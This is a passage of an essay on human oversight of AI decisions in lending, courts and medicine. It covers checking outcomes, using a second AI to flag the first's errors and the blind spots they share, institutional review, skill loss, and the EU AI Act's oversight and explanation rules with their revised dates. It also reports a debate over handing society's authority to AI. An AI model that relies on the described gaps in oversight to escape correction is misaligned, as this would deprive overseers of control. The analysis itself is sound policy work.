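The participants may reasonably have wanted a person to be responsible for the decision, as even a careless reviewer would be. They were also evaluating decisions about other people. The decorator might feel differently if he learned that an officer had spent eight seconds on his file, but he is unlikely to learn that from the refusal letter.

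### Checking results instead of reasons

Perhaps overseers don't need to be good at giving reasons, because they can judge AI by its results. Safety researchers can count driverless cars' crashes and compare them with those of human drivers, without needing a justification for each turn. A bank can likewise check whether its borrowers repay, and a hospital can check whether its patients recover.

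This is a good reply where results are visible, fairly quick and easy to agree on. A bank could learn how the applicants it refuses would have done by approving one in a hundred of them at random. It would lose money on some of those loans, but it would learn more about its model than it could from reading officers' notes. A court can't test its decision in the deposit case this way, because no later event will show whether the landlord or the tenant deserved to win.

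Sarid and Ben-Zvi also accept part of this reply. Their concern doesn't extend to algorithms whose outputs a person can verify independently, such as facial recognition, where a person can compare the two faces. Green's London example suggests some caution, because the police could compare the faces too and still trusted far too many matches.

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how far good results could justify handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems in many cases. Supporters argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that driverless cars are safer.

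Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The news site Axios stood by Mills's report. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

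Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the cases in which officials have to give reasons. Software could handle a bail decision from start to finish, but the decision is also an exercise of state power over a particular person. Statistics on reoffending would help show whether the software predicts well, but they wouldn't give the defendant a reason for the decision that he or she could contest.

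### Using AI to check AI

An overseer might also need less skill if a second AI looked for mistakes in the first one's work. The loan officer would only have to decide which system had the better argument, instead of finding every weakness herself.

This could also greatly reduce Bastani and Cachon's problem. Suppose the first system gets 10 files out of 1,000 wrong, and a second system disagrees with it on 20 files, including 8 of those 10. If the officer checks only these 20, 40% of them will contain a mistake, so she has a good reason to pay attention. If each check still costs her $5, a bonus of about $16 for each of those files would be enough, down from $625 when she checked everything. Bastani and Cachon similarly find that oversight costs less when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail.

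The other two mistakes would go undetected because both systems made them. Two systems are likely to make the same mistake when they lack the same fact, such as how well Leila interviewed. They also aren't independent if one sees the other's answer.

The officer would also work through only the 20 hardest files in every 1,000. An experienced officer might keep her skills that way, since she would constantly face real disagreements. A trainee who had never handled an ordinary file would find it much harder to tell which of two fluent arguments was right.

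### Moving oversight to institutions

Green thinks governments should respond to bad oversight by requiring agencies to justify their use of an algorithm in writing before adopting it, rather than by banning algorithms or leaving them to run alone. An agency that plans to rely on human overseers would also have to provide evidence that they improve decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm until it had democratic approval.

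Fewer people would then need to be good at giving reasons. A county might need a dozen people who can question a risk tool properly, instead of hundreds of officials who can each find its mistakes at the end of a long day. The agency could still have a language model draft its justification, but critics would find it easier to examine one public document than 100,000 case files.

Institutional review works less well for individuals. A panel might correctly approve a credit model that treats most people fairly but makes a serious mistake about the decorator. Someone still has to listen to him and recognise that he has a point. Yao raises a similar objection to keeping the necessary ability among a few experts, which can leave most affected people with no usable way to get reasons or remedies.

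Green's proposal would also create demand for research that hardly exists. If an agency had to prove that its overseers could explain and correct an algorithm's errors, it would have to test the overseers without the AI, preferably more than once.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some skills aren't worth preserving. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon. He once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they don't need that skill, because technology can now deal with many of those complications. At the same event, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills doctors still need to keep.

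Chehade's old skill became less important because surgeons had another way to do the same job. Similarly, losing the ability to give reasons may matter less where something else can serve the same purpose. A credit model can already calculate which factors lowered a score, so a bank loses little if its officers forget how to do that by hand. But the bank has no replacement for an officer who can point out that the model ignores savings, unless someone else does that job.

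Yao draws a related distinction between exercises that only produce a result and those that also teach judgment. A bank officer may learn what a good reason looks like by writing her first twenty refusals, but she probably learns nothing from writing the two-hundredth nearly identical one. The bank could automate the later refusals and still have her write the early ones.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, takes a much stricter view. He imagines an AI that always acts in people's interests and makes better decisions than they do, and compares the result to placing all of humanity under a guardian. People would gradually lose the ability to decide for themselves, and he thinks no benefit could make up for that harm. Anyone who shares that premise has a reason to resist even a perfect adviser. Most of the practical case for oversight doesn't depend on the premise, because current systems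 still make mistakes that somebody has to catch.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand what a system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 makes the organisation that uses the system responsible for its overseers' competence, training and authority, as the compliance company Holistic AI explains.

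An officer could be credited with all these abilities and still be unable to explain why a particular score is wrong. The article also doesn't require her to give reasons when she agrees with the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the difficulty of setting standards for effective oversight. One way to test for it would be to ask overseers to explain the errors in a set of cases.

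Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk AI system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The organisation using the system must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

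This comes fairly close to requiring the operative reason, since a bank would have to tell the decorator how much the score mattered. But the officer may not know that herself, and the bank could have software write the explanation.

A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed some of the dates:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 14, for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and courts | 2 December 2027 |
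| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 kept its original date because the amendment didn't change the act's general starting date, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* page notes. But people may not be able to use the right it grants yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

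The act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore keep using an old, largely unchanged credit model for years without meeting the oversight requirements. The amendment also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

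The Commission's draft guidelines would close one of the loopholes that Green criticised. Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act* that adding a human to the process wouldn't stop a system from being high-risk. But the act exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, including those that only improve the result of a completed human activity. Providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify. The maker of a tool that writes up judges' decisions might argue that the judge has already done the important part. Whether that argument works could depend on the final guidelines, which the Commission expects to publish by the end of 2026.
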